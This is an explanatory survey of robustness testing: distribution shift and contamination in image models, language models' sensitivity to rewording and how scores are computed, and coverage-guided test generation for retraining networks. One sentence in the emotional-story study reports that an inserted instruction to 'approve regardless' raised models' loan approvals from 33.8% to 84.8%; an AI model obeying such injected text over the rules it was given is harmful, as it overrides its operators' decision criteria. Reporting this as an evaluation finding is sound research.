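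Models with higher clean accuracy sometimes do worse on naturally different data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse on images from the new hospital. The differences in clean accuracy were small, and the pattern became obvious only when the researchers used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. They found some inverse relationship in four of five further datasets.

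They also showed how earlier studies could have missed it. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only versions trained for ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared.

The likely cause is a feature that helps the model on familiar data but misleads it on other data, like the hospital marks in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relationship.

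### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that progress on ImageNet-C would indicate general gains in robustness, since its corruptions are numerous and varied. If it does, developers could avoid much of the expense of collecting new data. More accurate models tend to do better on both corrupted and naturally different data, so testing this hope requires comparing models' effective robustness on the two rather than their raw scores.

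Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness to image corruptions with effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet images, using models trained on extra data or with a method meant to improve robustness. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between effective robustness to small pixel attacks and effective robustness on the re-collected images was −0.05. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on real satellite images.

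The 0.24 is weaker evidence than it looks because there was little real variation to predict. Hardly any model beat the line on the re-collected images by more than about 2 points, and chance alone can move a score by about 1 point. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts.

The best evidence that training on synthetic changes can help with natural ones comes from ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and others trained models on photographs altered by a method called DeepAugment. In Taori and colleagues' analysis, a model trained with DeepAugment and a second such method scored 11.2 points higher on ImageNet-R than its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would predict. A model trained against pixel attacks exceeded its predicted score by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more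 accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Koh and colleagues cite a case in which the synthetic and natural changes were more alike, where training with artificial blur improved performance on photographs that were really blurred.

Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under changed brightness or Gaussian blur predicted results on re-collected datasets better than accuracy under most other corruptions did, but no single corruption predicted results well on all of them. Training models on brightness changes or blur, however, did not substantially improve their effective robustness on those datasets.

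Both sides can be right about the cases they studied. Synthetic changes seem to help most when the natural change affects similar features, as with blur or the altered textures of a painting. An average over 15 corruptions is a poor substitute for data from the hospital or road where people will use the model.

### When the training data already contains the test conditions

A test of how a model handles unfamiliar conditions works only if those conditions were rare or absent in its training data. This was easier to ensure when most models trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of ordinary photographs. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where fog, blur, heavy compression and cartoons are common. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions and is often trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

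Models trained on extra data often do very well on ImageNet-era tests. Taori and colleagues found that some scored up to 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R. This could mean that varied data makes models more robust, or that the extra data already included many paintings like those in ImageNet-R.

The simplest form of contamination is a copy of the test image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on drawings with duplicates and 35% on those with no close match. They then retrained CLIP after removing every training image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet was. Its scores fell only slightly, which means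 that close matches could not explain most of its success.

But removing close matches leaves other drawings in the data, so a model may have trained on many sketches even if none closely matched a test image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions. They conservatively estimated that renditions made up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, or about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The dataset from the 2023 experiment was still at least 6.4% renditions.

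They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier identified as photographs. This model did markedly worse on renditions, and they concluded that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles came from training on those styles. The results of the two experiments are compatible because the first removed near-copies of the test images, while the second removed the whole style.

Another approach is to invent conditions that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions, each at five levels:

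- mosaics built from small, unrelated pictures
- "glitched" images with shifted strips and colours
- images redrawn as bent vertical lines
- overlaid geometric shapes
- overlaid patches of other images, called stickers
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

They applied these to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 images. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from the LAION data, and ImageNet-C was about 40 from it. The scores of the 58 vision models they tested also varied far more on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, where scores had levelled off. The distance measure and a search for similar web images both supported the conclusion that LAION-C's distortions were novel. Difficulty alone is weak evidence of novelty, since a familiar distortion can also destroy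 most of an image.

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on other photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
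| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. If a model's training data happened to include these distortions, this contamination might raise its score by 30 points without making it any better at handling other unexpected inputs.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, and did much better on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the best models have improved at handling unexpected inputs. This is more encouraging than the result for CLIP and renditions, though the models and kinds of change differed. The models also tended to make different mistakes from people, which suggests that they were using different cues.

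LAION-C's images are novel because they are unrealistic, since cameras will rarely capture a mosaic of unrelated pictures. A hospital's own recent scans are a more realistic test of a medical model, and if the hospital has kept them private, they are unlikely to be in web-scale training data.

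## Measuring whether language models withstand rewording

A language model reads a text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. People phrase the same request in many ways, and a dependable model should answer all of them equally well. This is harder to test than an image classifier's response to small pixel changes, because a small edit to a text can change its meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a question, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Testers therefore have to check whether each kind of change leaves the correct answer the same.

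### Which changes leave the answer alone?

| Change | Does the correct answer survive? | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Usually, unless they alter a number, a name or a word such as "not" | Protect those words and have people read a sample |
| Paraphrase | Usually, but a rewrite can add or lose a condition | Have people or other models compare the two versions |
| Formatting, such as spacing and punctuation | Yes, if the words stay the same | Compare the texts with the formatting removed |
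| Reordered options | Yes, but its letter changes | Update the answer key and leave out options like "both A and B" |
| Irrelevant addition | Only if it really is irrelevant | Have several people judge it independently |
| Changed names | Usually, unless the name carries information, as a currency does | Generate the names from a template and review a sample |
| Changed numbers | No, there is a new correct answer | Recalculate it by formula |

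When testers change the numbers in a problem, a model that repeats its old answer is wrong, so they measure whether the model still answers correctly.

Paraphrases need careful checking because language models often write them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect, had two judges assess every paraphrase and dropped any that either rejected. The research team then read 50 of the paraphrases and found none that changed the meaning. That result is reassuring, but it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

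Faulty paraphrases sometimes cause only a small share of the answer changes that a test records. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. One fine-tuned model changed its answer on 114 of 861 items, and rewrites that altered the clinical meaning accounted for only ten of those changes.

### Scores that disagree

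Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and two rewordings.

| Question | Correct answer | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | C | B |
| 3 | C | D | C | C |
| 4 | D | D | D | A |
| 5 | A | B | C | C |

There are n questions with k wordings each, and wording 1 is the original. Let aᵢⱼ be the model's answer to wording j of question i, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

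| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ÷ (n × k) | 60% |
| Accuracy on the worst wording | minⱼ (Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ÷ n) | 60% |
| Share of questions right in every wording | Σᵢ (minⱼ cᵢⱼ) ÷ n | 20% |
| Accuracy drop | accuracy on the original − mean accuracy on the rewordings | 0 points |
| Flip rate | Σᵢ Σⱼ≥₂ 1[aᵢⱼ ≠ aᵢ₁] ÷ (n × (k − 1)) | 60% |

The model's accuracy doesn't drop when the questions are reworded, so it is perfectly robust by that measure, yet six of its ten answers to reworded questions differ from the original answer. Two of those changes turn a right answer into a wrong one, two turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the two on question 5 replace one wrong answer with another. "Worst case" can mean either accuracy on the worst wording, which is 60%, or the share of questions answered correctly in all three wordings, which is 20% because only question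 1 qualifies.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports flips by direction, giving the share of originally correct answers that become wrong (here two of six, or 33%) and the share of originally wrong answers that become correct (two of four, or 50%). This is more informative than a single flip rate because only changes from correct to wrong harm the user.

Flip rates and accuracy losses also diverge in real models. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of questions under one kind of change, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. The paper infers that more of Qwen's flips were between wrong answers. Qwen may also have corrected more of its mistakes, which separate rates for right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips would show. In a more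 extreme case from *Predictive Entropy*, a model without the fine-tuning was 78.7% accurate although 74% of its predictions flipped under rephrasing.

### Wording or chance?

Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model takes the most likely word. Suppose a model approves a loan application in 10% of runs, regardless of how it is worded. Two runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A tester who ran each wording once would record a flip rate of about 18%, although the wording had no effect.

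To separate the effect of rewording from random variation, testers can run every wording several times and compare how often the answer changes between wordings with how often it changes between repeat runs of the same wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses a related baseline. It measures how often a model's decision changes when the situation is framed differently, then subtracts how often it changes under a plain paraphrase, so that changes any paraphrase would produce aren't attributed to the framing. On average over six model families, a more vivid narrative changed decisions no more often than a paraphrase did, but narration coloured by particular values changed them 21 percentage points more often.

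The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. Suppose accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 76% after rewording. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point drop is about ±11.5 points. But the tester can instead compare the answers to each question before and after rewording. If six answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, only those eight contribute to the difference, and the interval shrinks to about ±5.5 points, which is still wide enough that chance could explain the drop.

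When no simple formula gives a confidence interval for a score, testers often use the bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the original set, and recalculate the score. After doing this perhaps 2,000 times, they take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. They should draw each question together with all its wordings, because 50 versions of one question are much weaker evidence than 50 different questions.

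### A worked procedure: emotional stories and fixed rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories sway language models in decisions that should follow fixed rules. They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, lending and emergency triage. In one, the lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The procedure has five steps:

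1. Write paired texts. One adds a story of hardship to the case. The other adds a neutral passage, for example about a botanical garden, whose length is within 10% of the story's.
2. Add a check that the model can change its mind. Here the credit score rises to 700, so the model should now approve. A model that refused everyone would be unmoved by stories but would fail this check.
3. Run every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.
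4. Calculate the decision drift, which is the approval rate with the emotional text minus the rate with the neutral one, and the flip rate between paired answers.
5. Bootstrap a 95% interval with 2,000 resamples, and see whether it lies within 3 points of zero, a range that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible.

Drift can be zero even when answers flip. For example, if a model approves 2 of 20 runs with each text and those approvals all fall in different pairs, drift is zero but 4 of the 20 pairs flip. Chun and Elkins also compare entropy, which measures how divided the answers are. It is 0 bits if every run agrees and 1 bit if the runs split evenly between two answers.

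Across eight models, drift was −0.1 points (interval −1.7 to +1.4), and entropy differed by only 0.008 bits. Of 6,734 pairs, 194 (2.9%) flipped, and 45.4% of those flips favoured the applicant. Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to run-to-run chance because they were almost balanced. That is plausible, but the flips would also balance if the stories helped some applicants and hurt others. Measuring how often repeat runs of the same text flip would be a more direct test.

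The models responded correctly to changed facts 82.2% of the time. Most failures came from two grade appeals with debatable paperwork, while the lending and medical cases scored 97% to 100%. The small drift is therefore not a sign that the models ignored their input.

Some of the follow-up experiments are less conclusive. When Chun and Elkins removed the rules against considering personal stories and put the story among the facts of the case, drift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They call this negligible, but the upper end of the interval is well above their own 3-point margin. In five immigration cases, overall drift was small but distinguishable from zero, at +0.8 points, while drift for Llama-3-8B was +6.1 points.

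A pilot with stories that another model had written to be more persuasive gave a drift of +0.6 points but a flip rate of 43.2%. Strong effects in both directions could produce this result, but so could comparing answers from mismatched cases. Three of the nine cases have a favourable correct answer, so two answers from randomly chosen cases would differ about 44% of the time.

The result also applies only to stories. When the researchers inserted a direct instruction to approve regardless, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, although Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals hardly changed. Chun and Elkins estimate that stories sway people about 100 times more than models, but their figures for people come from earlier studies of different decisions.

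### Is the model fragile, or the scoring?

Much of the concern about wording began with prompt formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so comparing models in a single arbitrary format could be misleading.

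Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers score answers. Some testers don't let the model write a reply and instead take the listed option to which it gives the highest probability as its answer. Others search the reply for an exact string, so they mark a correct answer in unexpected words as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

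On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. Using the judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, which supports the view that rigid scoring was the problem elsewhere.

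When a language model judges the replies, the scoring itself could be sensitive to rewording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of equivalent instructions. One judge preferred the same reply under both instructions on only eight of ten questions, and the other on only seven. But those judges had to decide which of two replies was better, whereas the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* only compared a reply with a known answer. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with a second judge, and people's verdicts closely matched the judge's.

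Those human verdicts also limit the conclusion, because for 27% of the sampled questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. On difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The models ran without random word choice, so sampling probably did not cause these changes. Hua and colleagues show that average accuracy is stable, which is what someone comparing models needs to know, but a user who asks a question once may still get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided. They also did not rescore LLaMA-2-13B, so it is still unclear how much of the original 76 points was due to scoring.

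### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can solve familiar problems with new details. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Each template had conditions, such as a whole-number answer, and had to give the original answer when filled with the original values. The researchers read ten versions per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

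Another test added a clause to math problems that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
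|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Accuracy also varied between the 50 sets of problems, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

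A statistical critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that chance alone would produce such variation. A model that solves 80% of problems will typically score from 72% to 88% on a set of 100. In the critique's tests, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did better. All 25 did significantly worse with the irrelevant clause.

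Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, so even small gaps looked significant. The critics treated the original score as an estimate from 100 problems, with its own margin of error. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but said that extensive testing would add little to their main point. The critics' approach is right if the claim is about school problems in general and not just these 100.

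Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that compares each problem with its own variants. Accuracy changed significantly for eight. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the effect is probably real for some models, but far from all. The other models may also be affected, since a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points.

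They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When models wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. Whether arithmetic errors count against robustness depends on what is being measured. Such errors affect a user who needs the right total, but they are poor evidence that a model cannot reason.

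### Irrelevant details and newer models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Since the original clauses were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses irrelevant. It accepted one saying that some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one saying that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total.

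On the clauses that passed, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. This was also true of GPT-4o, a model from the 2024 study, so improvements in models since then cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the answers counted as errors were probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous problem.

This evidence is weakened by its reliance on a language model, GPT-5.5, to filter the clauses. GPT-5.5 may have rejected some clauses for the same reason that other models failed on them, which would remove real failures along with ambiguous problems. A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only modestly, though the drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human checks would be better evidence. The kiwi problem seems clear to most readers, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain every failure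 in 2024.

Plain paraphrases also had little effect in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which ran each one four times and found no reliable shift in any of four models across 262 matched prompts. Larger changes still lower scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the content of school problems as well as their wording. Accuracy fell by 1.1% to 4.8% for models including Grok 3, Llama 4 and GPT-4.1 when the new problems were unfiltered, and by 12% to 14% under the strictest filter. Some of that drop may be because the changes in content made the problems harder.

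## How models are retrained on generated tests

Software engineers often test a program by running it on many automatically varied inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and fixing whatever fails. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks. In one of its tests, a self-driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when shown a slightly darker version of the same image. Developers can add such images to the training data and retrain the model, hoping it will stop making these errors.

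*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers from one branch of this research, in which researchers try to exercise as much of a network as possible. Publications dipped in 2021, when several studies cast doubt on the approach, but work continues. For example, *FuzzInsight* (2026) examines how to configure tools for this kind of testing.

### From seed to retrained model

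| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose seeds | Existing examples | Starting inputs | The seeds come from the test set |
| Alter them | Seeds | Many new inputs | People can't recognise the results |
| Select | New inputs and the model's response to them | Tests worth keeping | The tests are nearly all alike |
| Label | Selected tests | Tests with answers | The alteration changed the correct answer |
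| Retrain | Training data and labelled tests | A new model | The model gets worse on other inputs |
| Re-evaluate | New model and evaluation data | A score | The evaluation data resembles the new training data |

Some tools generate tests and retrain the model once, while *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeats the loop until the model's accuracy under attack reaches a level the developer has set or the testing budget runs out.

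Seeds limit what a tool can find, because small alterations stay close to the original image. The tool in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) takes its seeds from the original test set, so a developer who retrains on the generated tests can no longer treat that set as independent of the training data.

Many tools change a seed's pixels directly, by adding noise, adjusting the brightness or covering a patch. Others use a generative model to compress the seed into a short list of numbers, change one of those numbers, and expand the list back into an image. The tool DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into curves and moves the points that define them.

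A generated test is usually given the label of its seed, on the assumption that the alteration left the correct answer unchanged. Pei and colleagues instead ran each input through several independently trained networks and treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. This works without labels but misses any error that all the networks share. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024) uses the model's own labels when the model is confident enough, which risks turning confident mistakes into training data. People label more reliably but slowly, so testers want to know which tests are most worth labelling by hand.

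### Neuron coverage

The simplest selection rule keeps every test the model gets wrong. Other rules score tests by what happens inside the network or by the probabilities it outputs.

Neuron coverage is the oldest of these scores. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single output. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

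neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) ÷ (number of neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5.

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 50% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 50% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 75% |

Test B adds nothing to the coverage, so a coverage-guided tool would discard it and keep C. But with a threshold of 0, B alone would cover all four neurons.

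Real networks behave similarly. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) measured coverage on a network of 258 neurons that reads handwritten digits. At a threshold of 0, a single image covered every neuron. At 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 test images reached 84% coverage and the other 9,978 could not raise it, so the score gives little information about those remaining images.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of finer criteria. One takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training, divides it into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range.

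### Surprise, uncertainty and loss

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argued that a test's value depends on how much it differs from the training data. They record the outputs of all the neurons for each input, which they call its activation trace, and compare traces by Euclidean distance:

surprise = a ÷ b

Here a is the distance from the new input's trace to the nearest training trace that the model puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If a is 2 and b is 4, the surprise is a/b, or 0.5. If a is 6, the surprise is 1.5, and the input is unusual for the class the model predicts. A second version uses the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training traces around the new one, so rarer traces score higher.

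Kim and colleagues score a set of tests by dividing the range of surprise from zero to a chosen maximum into equal intervals and calculating the share that contain at least one test. The maximum is necessary because surprise has no upper limit, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. They reported that choosing attacked images with a wide range of surprise improved accuracy after retraining by up to 77.5%.

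DeepGini uses only the probabilities that the model gives to the N classes:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

An input's score is the chance that two random draws from the model's predicted class probabilities give different classes. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58. For 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is about 0.19. The tester sends the highest-scoring inputs to people for labelling.

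Feng and colleagues measured how early each method placed the misclassified digits in its ranking, on a scale where 1 is the best possible order and a random order scores about 0.5. DeepGini scored 0.984, surprise coverage 0.658 and neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 only 0.385. DeepGini works poorly on errors that the model makes with high confidence. If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong class and 0.01 to each of two others, the test's DeepGini score is 0.04, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking.

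RobOT's score, first-order loss, estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss. Let x be the seed, x′ the test, ε the largest permitted change per pixel, and g the gradient of the loss at x′:

FOL(x′) = ε × Σ|gᵢ| − Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × gᵢ

The three-pixel image from earlier sections had a gradient of 2, −3 and 0. With ε = 0.04, the unaltered image scores 0.04 × 5 = 0.20, which equals the predicted rise in loss from the FGSM step. If the gradient is unchanged after that step, the second term is also 0.20 and the score is zero, which means that, by the gradient's estimate, the test raises the loss as much as the limit allows.

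A low score is not very informative unless the model misclassifies the test, because an image that the model classifies correctly with great confidence also has a gradient near zero. For Euclidean limits, Wang and colleagues use a formula without the second term, so a test that has already moved as far as permitted can still appear able to move further. One of their two selection methods takes equal numbers of tests from the top and bottom of the ranking, and the other samples evenly across the range of scores.

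### Why a network cannot be patched like a program

Neuron coverage is based on an analogy between neurons and the statements of a program. Tests can't reveal a bug in a statement they never run, so programmers try to run every statement. Testing a neural network leaves little code unrun. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input usually ran 100% of a system's code but activated fewer than 10% of its neurons, so they counted neurons instead.

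But errors may depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. It might mistake a clown for a car because one neuron responds to noses and another to red. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons, so the tests could reach 100% neuron coverage without including a clown. Some later criteria therefore count combinations or paths of neurons.

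The analogy is even weaker for repairs. As Wang and colleagues point out, a programmer fixes a bug by patching the code, which normally improves the program. Retraining adjusts parameters throughout the network, so it may leave the error in place or create new ones. In their experiments, retraining lowered clean accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 88.84% to 87.13%, a net loss of about 445 correct answers on 26,032 test images.

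Even a small image has an enormous number of slightly altered versions, and a model that misclassifies the image by a clear margin will also misclassify most of the closest ones. A tool can therefore report thousands of errors that all have the same cause. This similarity also makes retraining appealing, because a network that learns the right answer for one version will probably get many of the others right too. Developers have to measure how far the improvement extends.

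### Tests that are not valid

An altered image may no longer show anything recognisable, or it may clearly show something else. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to check images from five generators. A classifier had given every image a different label from its seed's. Two people judged each image, and the researchers excluded any on which the two disagreed. An image counted as valid if people could assign it to one of the classes.

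The table shows the results for handwritten digits and house numbers. The label columns give the share of valid images that still showed the seed's digit.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
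| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad, which uses a generative model, made convincing house numbers from images of a 5, but few of them still showed a 5. People read one of these images as a 1. If the classifier also answered 1, the tool recorded a correct answer as an error, and retraining on that image with the label 5 would teach the network to misread it. Across the five generators, an average of only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. All the seeds in both tasks were images of a 5, so other digits might give different figures.

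Automatic filters help only partly. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that flag an image as invalid if a network trained on the original data reconstructs it poorly. The filters agreed with people 78% of the time. One rejected many readable digits because their backgrounds weren't black. On larger photographs, both accepted every image that Sinvad produced, though people judged only 60% of them valid. Neither filter checks whether the label has changed.

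*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, April 2025) compared four test generators on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SinVAD made the model err on every ImageNet seed image, but some of the images it generated were plain black. DeepHunter found an error for 72% of CIFAR-10 seed images, but only 6% of the images it generated caused an error.

Mzoughi and colleagues also concluded that generators that find more errors tend to make less natural images. Their digit results are an exception, since AdvGAN had both the highest error rate, 99.1%, and the best naturalness score. That score uses another neural network, rather than human judgement, to measure how far an image is from its seed, so it penalises a realistic image that looks different from its seed.

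### Gains reported by RobOT and DILLEMA

Early results were modest. Pei and colleagues reported that retraining on DeepXplore's inputs gave up to 3% higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

RobOT's gains were far larger, but they are gains in accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues used four datasets of small images and fairly small networks. They generated tests with FGSM, PGD and three coverage-guided tools, selected between 1% and 10% of them, and trained the networks for 10 more passes through the data, or 40 for CIFAR-10. They then measured accuracy on 20,000 attacked images per dataset, half from FGSM and half from PGD. They reported a 67.02% increase in robustness, about 1.5 times the gain from tests chosen by DeepGini.

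"RobOT: Robustness-Oriented Testing for Deep Learning Systems" compared its loss-guided test generator with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, running each for 20 minutes. Retraining on RobOT's tests raised robustness by 51.1% on average, while retraining on ADAPT's raised it by 34.17%, although ADAPT produced more tests. This suggests that loss is a better guide than coverage for making models resist attacks.

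Many of the tests used for retraining came from the same attacks, at the same settings, as the attacked images used for scoring. When Wang and colleagues instead scored the models on tests from the three coverage-guided tools, robustness was 19 to 26 points lower on average. On CIFAR-10, even the models retrained using the better selection method classified no more than about 25% of those tests correctly. The retrained models resisted FGSM and PGD much better than other alterations.

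Newer tools can make larger and more realistic changes. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, chain together several existing models:

1. A captioning model describes the image, for example as a yellow bird on a twig.
2. A language model lists the details that could change without altering the correct answer, such as the colour.
3. It suggests alternatives and writes a new caption, such as a blue bird on a twig.
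4. An image generator draws the new caption while following the outlines of the original picture.

Baresi and colleagues generated 125,000 images from 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The error rate of ResNet18, a standard classifier, was 5.26% on the original test images and 53.29% on the generated ones. They then trained the classifier on the original and generated images together for 90 passes, and reported a 52.27% increase in accuracy on the generated images and a 20.19% improvement on the original test suite.

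The 20.19% can't be a gain in percentage points over the published baseline, because a model with a 5.26% error rate can improve by at most 5.26 points. It could be a relative reduction in errors, which would lower the error rate to about 4.2%, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. It also doesn't report whether the generated images used for scoring were excluded from the retraining data.

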